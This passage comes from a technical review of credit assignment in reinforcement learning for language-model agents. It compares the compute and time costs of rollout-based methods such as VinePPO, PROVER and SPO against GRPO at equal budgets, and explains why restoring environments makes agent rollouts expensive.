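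Other workloads may have a much lower r. Jung and colleagues used four GPUs for generation and four for training in their agent experiments. If both sets were equally busy, r was about 1, though the generation GPUs may have spent some of their time waiting for the environment. At r = 1 and K = 8, the condition allows only one segment. PROVER tests one segment, and only in some groups.

### What the estimate assumes

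The SK/2 estimate assumes that segments are equally long and that each rollout is as long as the rest of the original response. If the uncertain steps come late, rollouts from them are shorter and the method takes less compute than estimated.

It also assumes that uniform credit has a perfect baseline at every position, which favors uniform credit. GRPO instead subtracts the value of the prompt at every position. For the linking phrase in the five-step example, this gives a variance of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for a perfect baseline. With ten segments and K = 9, r has to exceed only about 1.8 for that phrase. Once the outcome is certain, rollouts have no noise but uniform credit still has some, so no amount of extra data lets uniform credit match rollouts on those tokens.

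The estimate treats errors on different tokens as independent, but under uniform credit the errors on a recurring habit add up. For a marker that appears in every step or in none, VinePPO matched uniform credit at about six steps even with no training compute (r = 0), and any training compute lowers that number.

Finally, the estimate's most doubtful assumption is an unlimited supply of prompts, and Kazemnejad and colleagues base their main argument for rollouts on it. They argue that hard problems with checkable answers are scarce, and that a problem the model has already fitted teaches it nothing more. If so, extra responses to the same problems help less than the formula assumes. They also note that in the usual reinforcement learning setting, the policy starts out random and more data helps more than a more precise update. A language model is already capable when this training starts,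 so they think it better to use computation to update its weights carefully. The steeper generalization slope of VinePPO fits this argument, though a comparison against GRPO with a larger budget would be a better test.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

Zhang calls it an open question whether a fixed budget should go to more rollouts with crude credit or fewer with precise credit, and found no paper that answers it systematically. Zhang conjectures that finer credit becomes more worthwhile as responses get longer. The break-even condition supports this only in part. Length alone does not affect the condition, because rollouts and training get longer in proportion. The number of segments matters, though, and if a method tests every step of a response that has ten times as many steps, r has to be about ten times as large. Finer credit for long responses is therefore more likely to be worthwhile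 if the method tests a few chosen places.

The evidence from VinePPO on this point is indirect. When Kazemnejad and colleagues raised K from 1 to 9 on the smaller model, each iteration took longer but training converged faster in total time. The formula gives the same ordering, since variance times computation falls as K rises. But this experiment only compares noisier and less noisy estimates of finer credit, and every method in their accuracy comparison trained on the same number of responses, not with the same amount of computation.

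PROVER's control run comes closest to an equal-budget test. Jung and colleagues gave GRPO as many extra attempts as PROVER, and GRPO gained nothing on average. They matched attempts rather than tokens, which favours GRPO. On the shopping task with the 4-billion-parameter model, the control sampled about a third more attempts than plain GRPO, while PROVER generated only 11.6% more tokens. PROVER's extra attempts use fewer tokens because each starts partway through the shortest successful attempt in the group.

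Comparing the methods at equal training time would have favoured PROVER less. On the search task, a PROVER training step took 2.25 minutes and a GRPO step took 1.39, so GRPO could have run about 60% more steps in the same time. On the household task, the difference was only 10%. The judge added 4 to 6 cents per step on these two tasks, which is little compared with the cost of eight GPUs.

Zhang audited the full text of 42 papers on credit assignment and found that 19 compared methods with the same model, data and budget. Another 21 matched them only in part, and for two the question didn't apply. Twenty-one papers gave a number for the extra cost of their credit method, 12 described it in words, and six left it out. Only 10 repeated the training runs to measure how much the results vary. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. But in about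 half of them, a reader cannot tell how much of the gain came from better credit rather than a larger budget.

### Why agents cost more

A rollout from the middle of a mathematical solution needs only the text so far, but one from the middle of an agent's task also needs the environment restored to its state at that point, including files, databases, browser sessions and any web pages that have since changed. Zhang notes that starting a container, opening a browser or loading a codebase can take seconds to minutes, while loading a new mathematics problem takes almost no time.

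The table shows the effect in Jung and colleagues' experiments with the 4-billion-parameter model. Tokens are in thousands per training step, and time is in minutes per step.

| Method | Tokens, household task | Time, household task | Tokens, search task | Time, search task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 237.0 | 3.39 | 37.6 | 1.39 |
| SPO-tree | 153.2 | 7.18 | 63.4 | 4.65 |
| SPO-chain | 421.2 | 6.73 | 72.3 | 4.77 |
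| CriticSearch | 227.1 | 4.64 | 45.8 | 3.25 |
| PROVER | 242.6 | 3.73 | 43.9 | 2.25 |

On the household task, SPO-tree generated a third fewer tokens than GRPO but took more than twice as long. Jung and colleagues attribute the extra time to restoring the environment and to branching in sequence, since each level of the tree must finish before the next can start. Counting tokens, as the SK/2 formula does, therefore underestimates how long rollouts take for agents.

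These runs already used reduced versions of SPO. Jung and colleagues considered the original chain method impractical for long tasks with changing environments, so they applied it only to successful attempts in groups with one to three successes and split each attempt into at most three segments. These restrictions may partly explain its poor results on agent tasks.

Longer tasks would take far more compute and time. In one setup that Zhang cites, agents fixing software bugs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. Nine rollouts from every turn would need 576 restored environments and about 38 million tokens for a single training response. At 30 seconds each, the restorations alone would take 4.8 hours if run one after another. Running them in parallel saves time but requires a separate copy of the environment for each rollout. Rollouts would also repeat actions that have effects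 outside the environment, such as sending a message or posting to a website.

Skipping the restoration can give the wrong answer, as Zhang shows with a small example. An agent chooses between two buttons, and a setting that doesn't appear in the conversation text takes one of two values with equal probability. In the recorded data, the agent always happens to press the button that matches the setting, and it always succeeds. These records fit a world in which the first button always works and the second works half the time, but they fit the reverse equally well. No number of such records can show which button deserves more credit, but pressing both from the same restored state would.

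Rollouts also add delay. Many agent training systems generate attempts and update the model at the same time to keep their GPUs busy, so by the time the judges, restorations and continuations have finished, the credit estimate may describe an older version of the model.

A learned critic avoids restoration because its only input is the record of the attempt. Zhang describes AgentPRM, a process reward model for agents that learns the values of turns from finished attempts instead of sampling continuations from each turn. It reportedly needs an eighth of the samples that rollout-based labelling does. But a critic that uses only the text has no access to the hidden setting either, so it lacks the information that restoration provides.
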